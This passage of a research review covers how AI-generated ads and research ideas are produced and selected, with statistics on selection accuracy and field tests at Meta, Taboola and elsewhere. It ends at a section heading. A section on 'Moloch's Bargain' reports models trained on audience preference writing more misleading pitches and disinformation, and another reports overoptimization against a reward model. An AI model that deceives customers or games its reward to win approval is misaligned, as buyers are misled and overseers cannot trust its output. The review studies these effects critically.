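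In *Beyond Quality*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write several headlines for each advertisement on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. They rewarded it for differences in wording and style as well as for accuracy and predicted clicks. On the live platform, the model raised the click-through rate by 1.4% and value to advertisers by 4.0%. Variety may not explain all of these gains, because the training also targeted clicks directly.

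Sameness across companies is harder to prevent. Doshi and Hauser compare the problem to a social dilemma, in which each writer benefits from using AI but readers get a narrower range of stories. If four shoe companies all choose "go further" because it tested well, each has made a reasonable decision, but runners can no longer tell the brands apart. A company that tests its own slogans won't detect this unless it includes its rivals' slogans in the test.

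## Experiments on how well people and models choose

A varied batch of slogans helps only if someone or something can find the good ones. Researchers have measured how well people and models do this, separately and together, mostly with product ideas and research proposals.

### Choosing among one's own ideas

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a field experiment at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, in mid-2024. The researchers randomly assigned 791 professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. They spent one day on a real problem from their business unit. They wrote five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Experts then rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

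Proposals by pairs without AI were 0.24 standard deviations better than those by individuals without AI. Against the same baseline, proposals by individuals with AI were 0.37 standard deviations better and those by pairs with AI were 0.39 better. People's initial ideas were better on average when they used AI, and the gap between a person's best and worst idea stayed about the same.

But people who used AI were worse at choosing. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs who used it. A random choice would be right 20% of the time. The comparison included 115 pairs without AI and 281 individuals or pairs with it, so chance would rarely produce a gap this large. However, selection was not one of the two main outcomes the researchers registered in advance.

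If scores and quality are normally distributed, picking the best of five ideas half the time requires a ρ of about 0.65, and picking it 37% of the time requires a ρ of about 0.42. With five ideas, the lower ρ reduces the gain from selection by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The better ideas at Procter & Gamble more than made up for this loss. With a thousand ideas, the same drop in ρ would reduce the gain by three quarters of a standard deviation.

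*The Cybernetic Teammate* concludes that human judgment is still valuable in selection. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it didn't compare human selection with a model's. People made the choice in every group, and those with AI may not have asked it for help in choosing. The researchers suggest that chatbots tend to affirm what users say, which could make users less critical, and that people may know an idea less well when AI helped to develop it. The first explanation fits poorly with the finding that people who used AI were 9 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to rank in the top 10%, although their proposals were better.

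### Novelty, workload and polish

De Freitas and colleagues collect evidence that evaluators mark down unfamiliar ideas. They cite Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2012), who found that even people who say they want creative ideas tend to associate novelty with impracticality. A 2017 study of R&D selection panels by Criscuolo and colleagues found that evaluators are less likely to prefer highly novel ideas when their workload is high. De Freitas and colleagues argue that workload makes people rely more on shortcuts that favor the familiar, though it is not itself a bias against novelty.

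This kind of bias does more damage in large batches. Suppose a fifth of the slogans are novel and just as good as the rest, and a creative director judges perfectly except for scoring every novel slogan half a standard deviation too low. A novel slogan should win 20% of the time, but it will win only about 10% of the time in a batch of ten and about 4% in a batch of a thousand, because a small handicap matters more when the winner has to beat more slogans.

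The order of questions can matter too. Grumbach, Lane and von Krogh (2026) found that assessing feasibility before novelty, rather than after, leads evaluators to select ideas that are better on average but less varied in quality. Suppose assessing novelty first lowers the average quality of the selected ideas by 0.2 standard deviations and makes their spread 10% wider. A perfect judge who then picks the best of ten ideas does slightly worse with the novelty-first set than with the feasibility-first set (1.49σ against 1.54σ above the feasibility-first average). With a thousand ideas, the judge does better with the novelty-first set (3.36σ against 3.24σ).

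There is less evidence that polish misleads people. De Freitas and colleagues cite Lee and Chung (2024) for the claim that evaluators can mistake the polish of AI-written ideas for quality, and they recommend putting all ideas into a common format before scoring. At Procter & Gamble, proposals written with AI were more than twice as long as those written without it. But among people without AI, longer proposals did not get higher ratings, and adjusting for typing errors hardly changed the estimated benefit of AI. Terwiesch and colleagues also found little effect when they had an AI rewrite human ideas. Polish may matter more when evaluators are hurried, and those at Procter & Gamble had no time limit.

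### Scores before and after an idea is tried

A rating of an idea is only useful if it predicts how well the idea will work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested this with research proposals on language models. Experts had written some of the proposals, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, had generated the rest. Other experts had already rated them. Forty-three researchers each carried out one randomly assigned proposal and wrote a short paper on it, spending an average of 103 hours. Then 58 reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

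| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas (19) | AI ideas (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, before the work | 4.60 | 5.38 |
| Overall, after the work | 3.97 | 3.41 |
| Effectiveness, before the work | 4.83 | 6.00 |
| Effectiveness, after the work | 4.78 | 4.13 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, the AI ones scored higher than the human ones. Afterwards they scored lower, but whether this reversal is statistically significant depends on whether one counts reviews or ideas. If each of the 181 reviews counts separately, human ideas score significantly higher overall and on excitement, effectiveness and soundness, though not on novelty. If each idea counts once, with its average score, none of the differences is significant.

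Counting ideas is the safer choice because reviews of the same project are not independent. If the scores that k reviewers give to a project correlate at r, then

independent reviews = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

If four reviewers' scores correlate at r = 0.4, a project has the equivalent of 1.8 independent reviews. The comparison is also between two groups of ideas, so even a thousand reviews of one unusually good human idea would be weak evidence about human ideas in general.

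The evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell more is stronger. Comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes much of the variation between ideas. The overall score fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and 0.63 for human ideas, a significant difference even with 43 ideas. The winner's curse is an unlikely cause because the researchers did not pick the ideas with the highest scores.

Scores before and after the work correlated only weakly in most cases, which is the more worrying result for a company that has to choose. For the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. Experts who read a proposal therefore had a low ρ, at least when quality is measured by what experts think of the finished work. A slogan is easier to assess than a research plan because the reader sees the finished product, but the reader still has to guess its effect on customers.

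*IdeaTaste* (2026), a larger and newer comparison, points in a similar direction. It had six current models write over 90,000 research proposals from literature available in 2025 and compared them with papers from 2026. Expert reviewers who did not know the source thought that the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which *IdeaTaste* takes as a sign of weaker directions rather than opportunities that people had missed. That may be right, but reviewers who distrust unfamiliar ideas would produce the same pattern, and nobody can tell which explanation is correct without trying the ideas.

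### Helping people screen submissions

The closest data to the marketer's problem come from a platform that runs idea contests for major advertisers. The platform's experts score the submissions, and the client later picks finalists. *Large language models augment or substitute human experts in idea screening* (Kireyev, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) uses 153 of these contests, with 74,436 ideas. It combines the experts' scores with a language model's ratings to predict the client's picks, then counts how far down the ranking a reader would have to go to find every finalist.

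Their ranking reduced the reading by 28.4% compared with sorting by the average expert score. They attribute 3.8% of this reduction directly to the language model and the rest to better weighting of the experts' scores.

Weighting helps when some experts predict a client's preferences better than others. Suppose one expert's scores correlate at 0.5 with the client's preferences and another's at 0.1, and the two experts' scores are unrelated to each other. The simple average of their scores correlates at 0.42, which is worse than using the better expert alone. Giving the better expert five times the weight raises the correlation to 0.51. A company with good records can make this improvement without generative AI.

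With the language model, five of the ten experts became redundant, compared with three with machine learning alone. But the experts whom the model could imitate best were not necessarily the worst ones, so a company can't assume that it would replace its weakest judges. The reading test also uses past contests whose finalists are known, whereas a person halfway down a new ranking doesn't know whether another finalist lies below. The clients' preferences are themselves early guesses about what will sell.

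Weeding out bad ideas seems easier to automate than finding the best one. *Can AI Help in Ideation?* examined 21 contests with 4,191 ideas. A simple statistical model efficiently screened out ideas that experts considered bad, but even the best earlier models could not match the experts in picking the best ideas. Meta's ranking model was also more useful for choosing a set of candidates than for choosing a single winner.

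### When a model explains its advice

A model can also recommend a decision and leave a person to make it. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 228 evaluators and 48 innovations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the evaluators were 72 experts and 156 non-expert screeners, and the innovations were entries to a health equity competition at MIT Solve, which runs challenges for social projects. One group worked without AI, another saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and a third saw the recommendation and a written reason for it.

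AI recommendations without reasons improved decisions. According to the summary of a later version of the study by De Freitas and colleagues, adding reasons made people follow the advice more often, but their decisions were no better than those of people without AI. The evaluators did not get better at telling good advice from bad. They also looked less closely at the entries and were particularly likely to follow recommendations to reject. The effect was strongest in borderline cases, where a second opinion should be most useful.

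Evaluators can follow advice more often without becoming more accurate. Suppose GPT-4 gives the right recommendation for 80 of 100 entries. An evaluator who follows 90% of its right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones makes 80 correct decisions. If written reasons raise these shares to 95% and 85%, the evaluator follows four more right recommendations but also five more wrong ones. They then follow the advice in 93 cases instead of 84 but make only 79 correct decisions.

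De Freitas and colleagues therefore suggest leaving out the reasons when people screen ideas. They also suggest having a model write the strongest case for each idea before anyone scores it, so that unusual ideas are considered fairly. But leaving out reasons can remove information the marketer could check, such as "this slogan copies a competitor". A useful experiment would compare short, checkable facts with the kind of general argument that GPT-4 provided.

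Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that the verdicts of four human experts were the standard for a correct decision. If so, an evaluator who saw promise that the experts had missed would have counted as wrong.

### Models choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models choose without human help. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. The models then had to pick which of two proposals the researchers preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%.

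The human figure of 77% depends on discussion and on leaving out close calls. Before discussion, researchers agreed only about 53% of the time, barely above chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement on the preferences they felt strongly about was 68%. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Agreement reached 77% when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Experts thus agree fairly well on clear cases they have discussed, but a test of their first impressions on all pairs would show much less agreement.

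With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and nearly all the models scored too close to 50% to rule out guessing. Those models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. General ability therefore doesn't seem to guarantee good judgment of proposals, although the sample is too small to compare the models reliably with each other. One reader of the forum post announcing *TASTE* objected that neither the models nor the people had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

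In *IDEAREWARD*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test from conference submissions and recent papers. A program reduced each paper to its basic idea, and the models had to pick which of two ideas came from the paper with better peer reviews or more citations. The researchers compared 23 existing evaluators with a reward model they trained on 19,670 pairs.

Such percentages are easier to compare with earlier results after converting them to ρ. For normally distributed scores and quality,

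share of correct choices = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

| Selector | Standard | Correct choices | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Researchers' preferences | 60% | 0.31 |
| Another researcher | Researchers' preferences | 77% | 0.75 |
| Best of 23 existing evaluators | Peer reviews | 62.8% | 0.39 |
| Trained reward model | Peer reviews | 67.8% | 0.53 |
| Best of 23 existing evaluators | Citations | 60.6% | 0.33 |
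| Trained reward model | Citations | 72.4% | 0.65 |

These values of ρ are probably too high for ordinary batches, because both tests leave out close calls. Still, even 60% accuracy is useful. At a ρ of 0.3, picking the best of 100 gains 0.75σ, if the model doesn't have the kind of blind spot that causes overoptimization.

*IDEAREWARD* did find blind spots. Two experts chose the better idea in each of 50 pairs, where one idea came from a person and the other from a language model. Eight reward models built to rate ordinary chatbot answers agreed with the experts on only 8% to 41% of these pairs, which is worse than random guessing. A likely reason is that these models favor the polished way language models write, which people in the experiments above seem largely to have resisted. Xin and colleagues also report that evaluators with access to a literature search kept judging already published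 ideas to be novel.

The trained reward model agreed with the experts on 98% of the same pairs. However, its training data included pairs of human and AI ideas, so it may have learned to recognize whether a human or an AI wrote an idea instead of how good the idea is.

### Learning from past decisions

Training on past verdicts makes a model better at predicting verdicts of the same kind. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested models on management research ideas at four levels of quality. Eleven leading general models barely beat chance. Models further trained on journals' publication decisions did better than both the general models and human experts.

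Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, applied models of this kind to economics. The models rate a short description of an idea, and were trained on labels based on the prestige of the journal that published each paper. Li compared 912 papers written entirely by AI with 41 human papers from two leading journals. On average, the models gave the human ideas a 47% chance of being exceptional and the AI ideas a 17% chance. Li concludes that weaker ideas account for about 71% of the overall gap in quality.

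The comparison is partly circular, because the human papers had already passed the kind of selection that the models learned to predict. The models' labels also look unreliable in absolute terms. Only nine of the 41 human papers came from a journal in the tier that defines "exceptional", but one model put 73% of the 41 in that tier. The same model gave the AI papers an average chance of 31%, while the other model gave them 2%. The two models agreed much better on how to rank the papers, and best-of-N selection needs only a ranking. A company that published everything above a fixed score would need the scores themselves to be reliable.

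A model trained this way can also preserve a panel's habits. De Freitas and colleagues describe how people who screen ideas together gradually develop unspoken criteria, which newcomers learn by watching which ideas get through. A new colleague with different views can still upset this consensus, but a model trained on the panel's decisions turns it into a score that looks neutral. If the shoe company's directors have rejected every joke for ten years, a model trained on their decisions will reject jokes too, even if runners might like them. De Freitas and colleagues recommend training on sales or other later results where they exist.

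### Panels of model judges

Using several models would help a great deal if they made different mistakes, but the nine models in Kohli's study, which Hill reports, were worth only about two independent votes. If the formula for reviewers applies to them, their votes had an average correlation, r, of about 0.44. A hundred models with the same correlation would then be worth about 2.3 independent votes, because the total cannot exceed 1/r.

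Suppose each model has a ρ of 0.3. Averaging the scores of nine models with independent errors would raise ρ to 0.69, but averaging nine that are equivalent to only two independent models would raise it to 0.41. That is still a worthwhile improvement if scores cost two cents each. But a marketer who treats unanimous approval from the nine models as nine separate opinions will be too confident.

Models may share errors because they learned from similar text or because they all received the same incomplete brief. Using more varied models reduces only the first problem. If the brief leaves out that serious runners dislike free gifts, a human panel reading it could miss this too. Hill also cites a 2026 study by Addis and colleagues, in which repeated ChatGPT ratings of creative work were about as consistent with each other as expert ratings, but differed from the experts' scores in level and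 spread.

### Choosing experiments and choosing proposals

What researchers call taste includes choosing experiments as well as judging written proposals. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how well AI systems choose experiments compared with human experts. Domain experts set the baseline for each task, and the task does not change after that.

Choosing experiments differs from choosing proposals mainly in the feedback. A researcher who chooses a poor experiment often finds out soon and can try something else. In *TASTE*, a model has to get a single comparison right without seeing any results. The marketer faces both situations. Live tests quickly show which slogans get clicks, and a model could become very good at choosing which slogans to test next. But a slogan's effect on the brand's reputation may take years to appear, and the directors may never agree on what that effect was.

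The standard of success also differs. An experiment's result can show whether it was worth running, whereas *TASTE* rewards agreement with researchers. A model that disagrees with the researchers may have worse judgment, or it may have detected something they missed, and *TASTE* would score both as errors. The results from Si and colleagues are a reason to take the second possibility seriously. If experts' first impressions correlate at 0.2 with later success, then a model whose ratings correlate at 0.9 with the experts' and contain no other information about success would correlate with success at only 0.18.

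Later outcomes are not a neutral standard either. Citations may reward fashionable topics, and a model that learns one standard can fail on another. In tests by Xin and colleagues, SciJudge, an evaluator trained on research ideas, was the best of the 23 existing evaluators at predicting citations, but its 51.6% accuracy on peer reviews was close to guessing. Choosing which standard to train on is a matter of judgment in Hill's sense that accuracy figures cannot settle.

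Most companies never find out how good their selection is, because they don't build what they reject. De Freitas and colleagues point out that this hides screening failures. Rejected slogans, however, are fairly cheap to test. The shoe company could add 20 random rejects to each live test and compare their click rates with those of the slogans its model or creative director chose. If the rejects do just as well, the company is paying for selection that doesn't work.

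## Field experiments in advertising

Live tests of advertisements record what customers do, so they avoid some of the doubts about ratings by experts and survey participants. They also show within days whether a model's predictions were right. Their main weakness is that most count only opens or clicks.

### Fifty emails at Meta

The experiment by Lee and colleagues is the most detailed example. Their system prompted a language model to rewrite a human-written email in five versions that would perform better. A ranking model put the five in order. The language model then read the ordered list, identified what the better versions had in common, and wrote five more. The ranking model ordered all ten, and the top one went to human reviewers. The system ran this process several times in parallel.

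The ranking model learned only from comparisons within past experiments. Open rates from different campaigns are hard to compare because a dull email sent before a holiday may do better than a good one sent in January. Within an experiment, two emails go out at the same time to random halves of one audience, so they differ only in their content.

The main test had 10 human-written emails and 40 AI-refined ones. The best AI email had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one, and the top six were all AI emails. With four times as many entries, however, AI would often have taken the top six places even if its emails were no better. The chance of this is

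(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36 × 35) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46 × 45) = 24%

AI emails also took eight of the top ten places, the same as their share of the entries. Only 22 emails beat the average human email, and at least two of those were written by people, so at least half of the AI emails did no better than the average human one. In two smaller campaigns, the best AI version beat the best human version by 46.7% and 36.2%, but most of those entries were also AI versions. If people and AI wrote equally well, an AI version would come first in all three campaigns 48% of the time.

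Quantity doesn't explain the size of the lead as easily. Based on figures from the paper's simulation, the gap between the winner's open rate and the best human email's was about 0.46 times the average human open rate. Since this was a 45.1% lead, the best human email must have been only about 2% better than the average human one. If all 50 emails came from one normal distribution with so little spread, the best of 40 would typically beat the best of 10 by about 1%.

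The winner's curse can't explain it either. If the three batches were equal in size, each email first went to about 34,000 people. With an open rate of 20%, chance would move each measured rate by only about 1% of its value. A few of the AI emails therefore seem to have been much better than anything the people wrote, although the typical AI email was not. The ranking model's contribution is unclear because the test included no AI emails written without its guidance.

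### Whether the winners were on the slate

Lee and colleagues judge their ranking model by recall, the share of the winning emails that a slate contains. Six emails counted as winners because they beat every human-written email.

| Slate | Share that beat the average human email | Winners on the slate | Winners on an average random slate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking model's top 10 | 30% | 0 | 1.2 |
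| Ranking model's top 20 | 50% | 4 | 2.4 |
| Ranking model's top 30 | 53% | 5 | 3.6 |
| All 50 | 44% | 6 | 6 |

Recall matters because a live test can eliminate bad emails but can't recover good ones that were never entered. In the simulation, a slate of the 10 human emails and the ranking model's top 10 AI emails never produced a winner, however many people received them. With the model's top 30 AI emails, the test almost always produced a winner after about 10,000 recipients.

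But six winners are too few to show how good the ranking model is. A random slate of 30 would contain at least five of them 22% of the time, and a random slate of 10 would miss all six 24% of the time. The figures may also understate the model's usefulness, because the AI emails in the test were chosen partly by its scores. It might do better at sorting unfiltered drafts, which include more obvious failures.

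The shoe company would need far more than 10,000 showings. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting a 45% improvement in an email open rate of 20% takes about 320 recipients per version. Detecting a 10% improvement in a click rate of 1% takes 158,000.

### Why a second round of refinement backfired

Before the live campaigns, Lee and colleagues tested how often the language model should revise its work. They trained two ranking models on separate sets of past experiments. One guided the revisions, and the other only scored the results. Converting the average scores into the chance that a revised text beats an unrevised one gives:

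| Rounds of revision | According to the guiding model | According to the independent model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 59% |
| 2 | 58% | 56% |
| 3 | 57% | 54% |

The first round improved both scores. After that, the independent score fell while the guiding score hardly changed, which shows overoptimization after very few steps. The language model was probably adapting to quirks of the guiding model that the independent model did not share.

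The two ranking models may also share mistakes. If they do, even the first round helped less than the table suggests. Lee and colleagues used only one round in the live campaigns, so the evidence against a second round comes from a model's scores rather than customers' responses.

### Adaptive testing

An ordinary A/B test sends every version to equally many people until the end, while an adaptive test sends the versions that are doing well to more people. Lee and colleagues used Thompson sampling. They split the first batch equally, then gave each version a share of every later batch equal to its current probability of being the best.

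Suppose two slogans have each been shown 10,000 times, and one got 110 clicks while the other got 100. The first has about a 76% chance of being better, so it gets 76% of the next batch. The second gets the other 24%, which is enough for it to catch up if the first slogan's lead was luck.

In the simulation with 30 AI emails and 100,000 recipients, adaptive testing cut the average loss from sending weaker emails by 65% compared with an equal split. It hardly changed which email was finally chosen, even with fewer recipients, perhaps because the winner was so far ahead. At Meta, adaptive testing therefore helped mainly by sending weak emails to fewer customers during the test.

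Adaptive tests need results before the next batch goes out. Opens and clicks arrive quickly enough, but purchases may not. The results are also harder to interpret. If the leading slogan is shown mostly on a weekend when people click more, its overall click rate will look too high. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in their two smaller campaigns by comparing versions only on the first, equally divided batch.

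### Advertising text trained on clicks

Facebook offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained the tool's language model on click-through rates. Meta used past advertisements that differed only in their text to train a reward model to predict which text got more clicks, then used the reward model's scores to train the language model. Meta had to add a length penalty because the language model tended to write overly long text.

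In a field experiment in early 2024, 34,849 American advertisers were randomly given either a new model or an older one that imitated selected advertisements. Click-through rates were about 3.3% with the new model and 3.1% with the older one, a relative increase of 6.7%. The 95% confidence interval for this increase runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be tiny or quite large.

The experiment compared two AI models, so it doesn't show whether either writes better than people. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more variants, and Facebook's delivery system favors the variants that perform best. Some of the gain may therefore come from having more texts to choose from.

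### AI images in ordinary campaigns

In July 2023, a free image generator became available to advertisers on Taboola, a platform that places advertisements on news sites. In *AI in disguise*, Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) found 4,633 advertisements, from 202 advertisers, in campaigns where the advertiser had launched AI-generated and human-made images for the same product on the same day.

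Overall, the AI images had a click-through rate of 0.76%, compared with 0.65% for the human ones. Within matched groups of advertisements, the difference disappeared, probably because AI images appeared more often in campaigns that would have got many clicks anyway. With all controls, the estimate is compatible with anything from 13% fewer clicks for AI images to 6% more, so the lack of a significant difference does not rule out a loss that an advertiser would care about.

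Five people then rated how artificial each image looked, without knowing its source. AI images had about 33% higher odds of a click than human-made ones when both looked definitely human-made, and about 21% lower odds when both looked definitely AI-generated. Near the middle of the scale, they did about equally well.

Exner and colleagues did not randomize how artificial an image looked, so their results don't establish that viewers respond worse to AI images because they recognize them as AI. Garish colors, for example, might put people off whatever they think of AI. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2, which is now very old, but *AI in disguise*, a set of slides by Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues, reports that newer image models still vary in how artificial their images look.

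### Why other comparisons disagree

Two experiments favor AI images more clearly. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* summarizes a test on Google's display network in which advertisements made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than those by human experts. Human advertisements modified by AI did no better than the originals. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that advertisements with a label disclosing the use of AI had click-through rates about 31.5% lower than unlabeled human advertisements.

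These percentages are uncertain. MBI Deep Dives' *Digital Advertising's "Bitter Lesson" Moment* reports that the test ran for four months on cosmetics advertisements and had just over 100,000 views. If the click rate was about 1%, reliably detecting a 19% difference would take about 44,000 views per version, and the test split its views among several versions.

The other experiment took place on Instagram, for a company that sells outdoor activities. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) reports average click-through rates of 0.98% for the AI images, 0.65% for a professional designer's, and 0.78% for images from an AI system that aimed only at beauty. When the company reused the AI images 18 months later, the images got 3.38%, compared with 3.24% for its current human-designed campaign. Their lead over human work had shrunk from 51% to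 4%, though the second comparison was with different human work and in a different season.

Daviet and Nishimura (2026) explain in *Online Appendix* that the AI system used one neural network to learn which images managers found acceptable for the brand and another to learn which images got clicks. Over nine rounds of tests, the system chose the images predicted to be most informative. Images with high predicted click rates had limited overlap with those with high predicted acceptability, so a marketer who selected only by clicks would often have picked images that the managers disliked.

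*AI-Generated Ads Perform Worse Than Human-Made Ones* (Peruta, 2026), in the *Harvard Business Review*, presents the main contrary result, from a consumer study that Ipsos' *AI Ads Are Good Enough — And That's the Problem* (2026) describes in detail. The researchers had Google's Gemini work out a brief from each of ten commercials by major brands and turn it into a list of shots. OpenAI's video model Sora 2 then produced a new commercial from each list. The human-made commercials scored 14% higher on predicted short-term sales and 17% higher on predicted long-term brand health.

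Few viewers recognized the AI commercials as AI-made, though two accounts of the same study differ on how many. Ipsos says 25% were at least somewhat confident that AI had made them, while Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) gives 13%.

The test had 3,000 viewers but only ten pairs of commercials, so one unusually good or bad commercial could shift the averages a lot. Ipsos also sells the test that produced the predictions. More importantly, the study compares selected human work with nearly unselected AI work. The human commercials had already passed a brand's selection process. The researchers made several attempts at some of the AI commercials, but only to avoid visible errors such as distorted bodies.

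In the University of Minnesota's *AI-generated ad slogans may rival those made by experts*, 6,000 consumers rated magazine advertisements with either the original slogan or one by ChatGPT. The average ChatGPT slogan did worse than the original in nearly every product category, but the best of several ChatGPT slogans did nearly as well as the original, and sometimes better. If the best slogan was picked and evaluated using the same ratings, the winner's curse makes it look somewhat better than it is.

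*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) found that, even without live testing, participants preferred AI-written advertisements based on standard persuasion principles 59.1% of the time. But a choice between two texts in a survey doesn't show that an advertisement would lead to a purchase.

| Test | Human side | Selection or guidance on the AI side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta emails (Lee and colleagues) | 10 emails | Ranking model and reviewers, then a live test | Best AI email had 45.1% more opens than the best human one |
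| Taboola images (Exner and colleagues) | Images in the same campaigns | Advertisers chose the images | No significant difference in clicks |
| Google display (NYU Stern) | Experts' advertisements | Researchers directed the image generators | Up to 19% more clicks for AI |
| Instagram images (INFORMS) | One designer's images | Nine rounds of tests and managers' verdicts | 51% more clicks for AI, later 4% |
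| Commercials (Ipsos) | Ten broadcast commercials | Removal of visible errors | Human work 14% ahead on predicted short-term sales |
| Magazine slogans (University of Minnesota) | Published slogans | Consumer ratings | Average AI slogan worse, best about equal |

AI tends to do better in tests where someone chose among its outputs based on how people responded, as expected from best-of-N selection. The tests also differ in medium, AI model and year, so selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

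### What a click measures

An email open mostly shows that the recipient reacted to what they could see in their inbox. A click shows that they wanted to know more or clicked by accident. Neither shows that they bought anything. Suppose a slogan promising free socks has a click rate of 1.3%, and 2% of those who click buy a pair of shoes. A slogan about injuries has a click rate of 1%, and 3% of those who click buy a pair. The first slogan gets 30% more clicks but sells 26 pairs per 100,000 showings, compared with 30 for the second.

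Companies know this but use clicks because purchases are rare. If 0.03% of showings lead to a sale, detecting a 10% improvement takes about 5.3 million showings per slogan, 34 times as many as for clicks. Jiang and colleagues give this reason for training Facebook's model on clicks, which they call a proxy for the real goal.

In campaigns that aimed for purchases, Exner and colleagues found no significant difference between AI and human images in the share of clicks that led to a purchase. The estimate was imprecise, though, and they had no data on the advertisers' own web pages. BestMediaInfo's *AI-generated ads deliver human-level CTR in live campaigns* says that a newer version of the study also found stable conversion rates. This is some reassurance that, at least on that platform, AI images don't merely attract curious people who never buy.

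Nobody has comparable evidence on how the winning versions affect brands. The live tests described above did not measure whether customers later trusted the company more or remembered its name. The Ipsos scores are meant to predict these effects, and they favor people. A marketer who wants quick sales and one who wants a lasting reputation could therefore read the same research and reasonably make different choices.

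### Who saw which version

A test on an advertising platform can mislead even about clicks, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees each version. Suppose serious runners click on any shoe advertisement 2% of the time and everyone else 0.5% of the time. If the algorithm shows slogan A to an audience that is 60% serious runners and slogan B to one that is 40%, A gets a click rate of 1.4% and B gets 1.1%. A appears to be 27% better, although each person is equally likely to click on either.

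Exner and colleagues cite Braun and co-authors (2024) for the view that such tests measure the combined effect of the advertisement and the targeting. A company may want to know this combined effect if it will keep advertising on the same platform, but if it plans to print the slogan on a shoe box, it needs to know the effect of the words alone.

Exner and colleagues think targeting had little influence on their results. The better evidence for this is that results from the first few days of each campaign, when the algorithm had little data on the images, were similar to the overall results. Part of their reasoning is that AI and human images did not differ significantly in daily showings, but their estimate implies about 27% fewer showings for AI images and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.06).

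More data doesn't remove this problem. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) tested 2,000 advertisements across 400 campaigns in separate areas, and still describes its estimates as conditional on the platform's algorithm. Emails are simpler to test, because the sender can randomly assign versions to recipients.

Some advertising campaigns aim to show different versions to different people. In *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?*, Zaino reports a study of 21,000 consumers in which personalized AI videos got higher click-through rates than images or generic videos. In such a campaign, the marketer doesn't have to find a single best version but has many more versions to check.

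### When false claims win

An audience may also prefer an advertisement because it is untrue. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches for real products, and GPT-4o mini, playing 20 different customers, chose between them. The researchers trained the models on the winning pitches and, in a second method, also trained them to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o then checked new pitches for claims that misrepresented the product.

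For Llama, the second method raised the share of misleading pitches from 2.28% to 2.60%. For Qwen, the first method raised it from 0.91% to 1.43%. El and Zou report these as increases of 14% and 57%, but on 1,024 products they amount to about three and five more misleading pitches. Qwen's pitches became hardly any more popular, so the added deception came with almost no commercial benefit. The added claims could be ordinary. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

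The evidence is stronger for social media posts, where the share of Qwen's posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66% to as much as 4.79%. But Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53% after the same training, so this kind of optimization doesn't always make a model less truthful. The customers in the training were simulated, but real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the descriptions were more persuasive, but not that false claims were the reason.

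Even when few slogans contain false claims, selecting from a larger batch can make the chosen slogan more likely to contain one. Suppose 2% of slogans contain a false claim, and their click rates average one standard deviation higher than the rest. The most-clicked slogan will contain a false claim about 7% of the time in a batch of ten and about 27% of the time in a batch of a thousand. Someone should therefore check at least the leading slogans before the company uses them, and preferably the whole batch before the test, because customers see false claims during the test too.

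### Where people still decided

People contributed to all of these tests, even where the headline credits AI. At Meta, they wrote the emails the AI started from, reviewed the slate before launch and decided to measure opens. Advertisers on Facebook wrote the original text and chose up to five versions to run. Daviet and Nishimura relied on managers to say what suited the brand. In the Ipsos study, the AI commercials used briefs that Gemini had extracted from finished human work, so people had already decided whom to address and what to promise. Of the ten pairs, the two Cheerios commercials had the highest combined score, which Ipsos credits to their shared brief about staying healthy for the people who need you.

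None of the tests varied these contributions, so their value is unknown. Meta could have started some AI emails from a senior copywriter's text and others from a beginner's. If the best emails from each group had performed equally well, writing the seed text would require little expertise. Reviewers are harder to evaluate by open rates, since part of their job is to stop emails that many people would open but some would complain about.

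The choice of metric affects every other step. Meta trained its ranking model on past engagement, wrote its prompts to increase engagement, and judged the live test by engagement. If opens were a poor guide to sales, all three steps would have shared the same flaw, and a larger test would only have made the company more confident in the wrong result.

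## Observed markets for books and images

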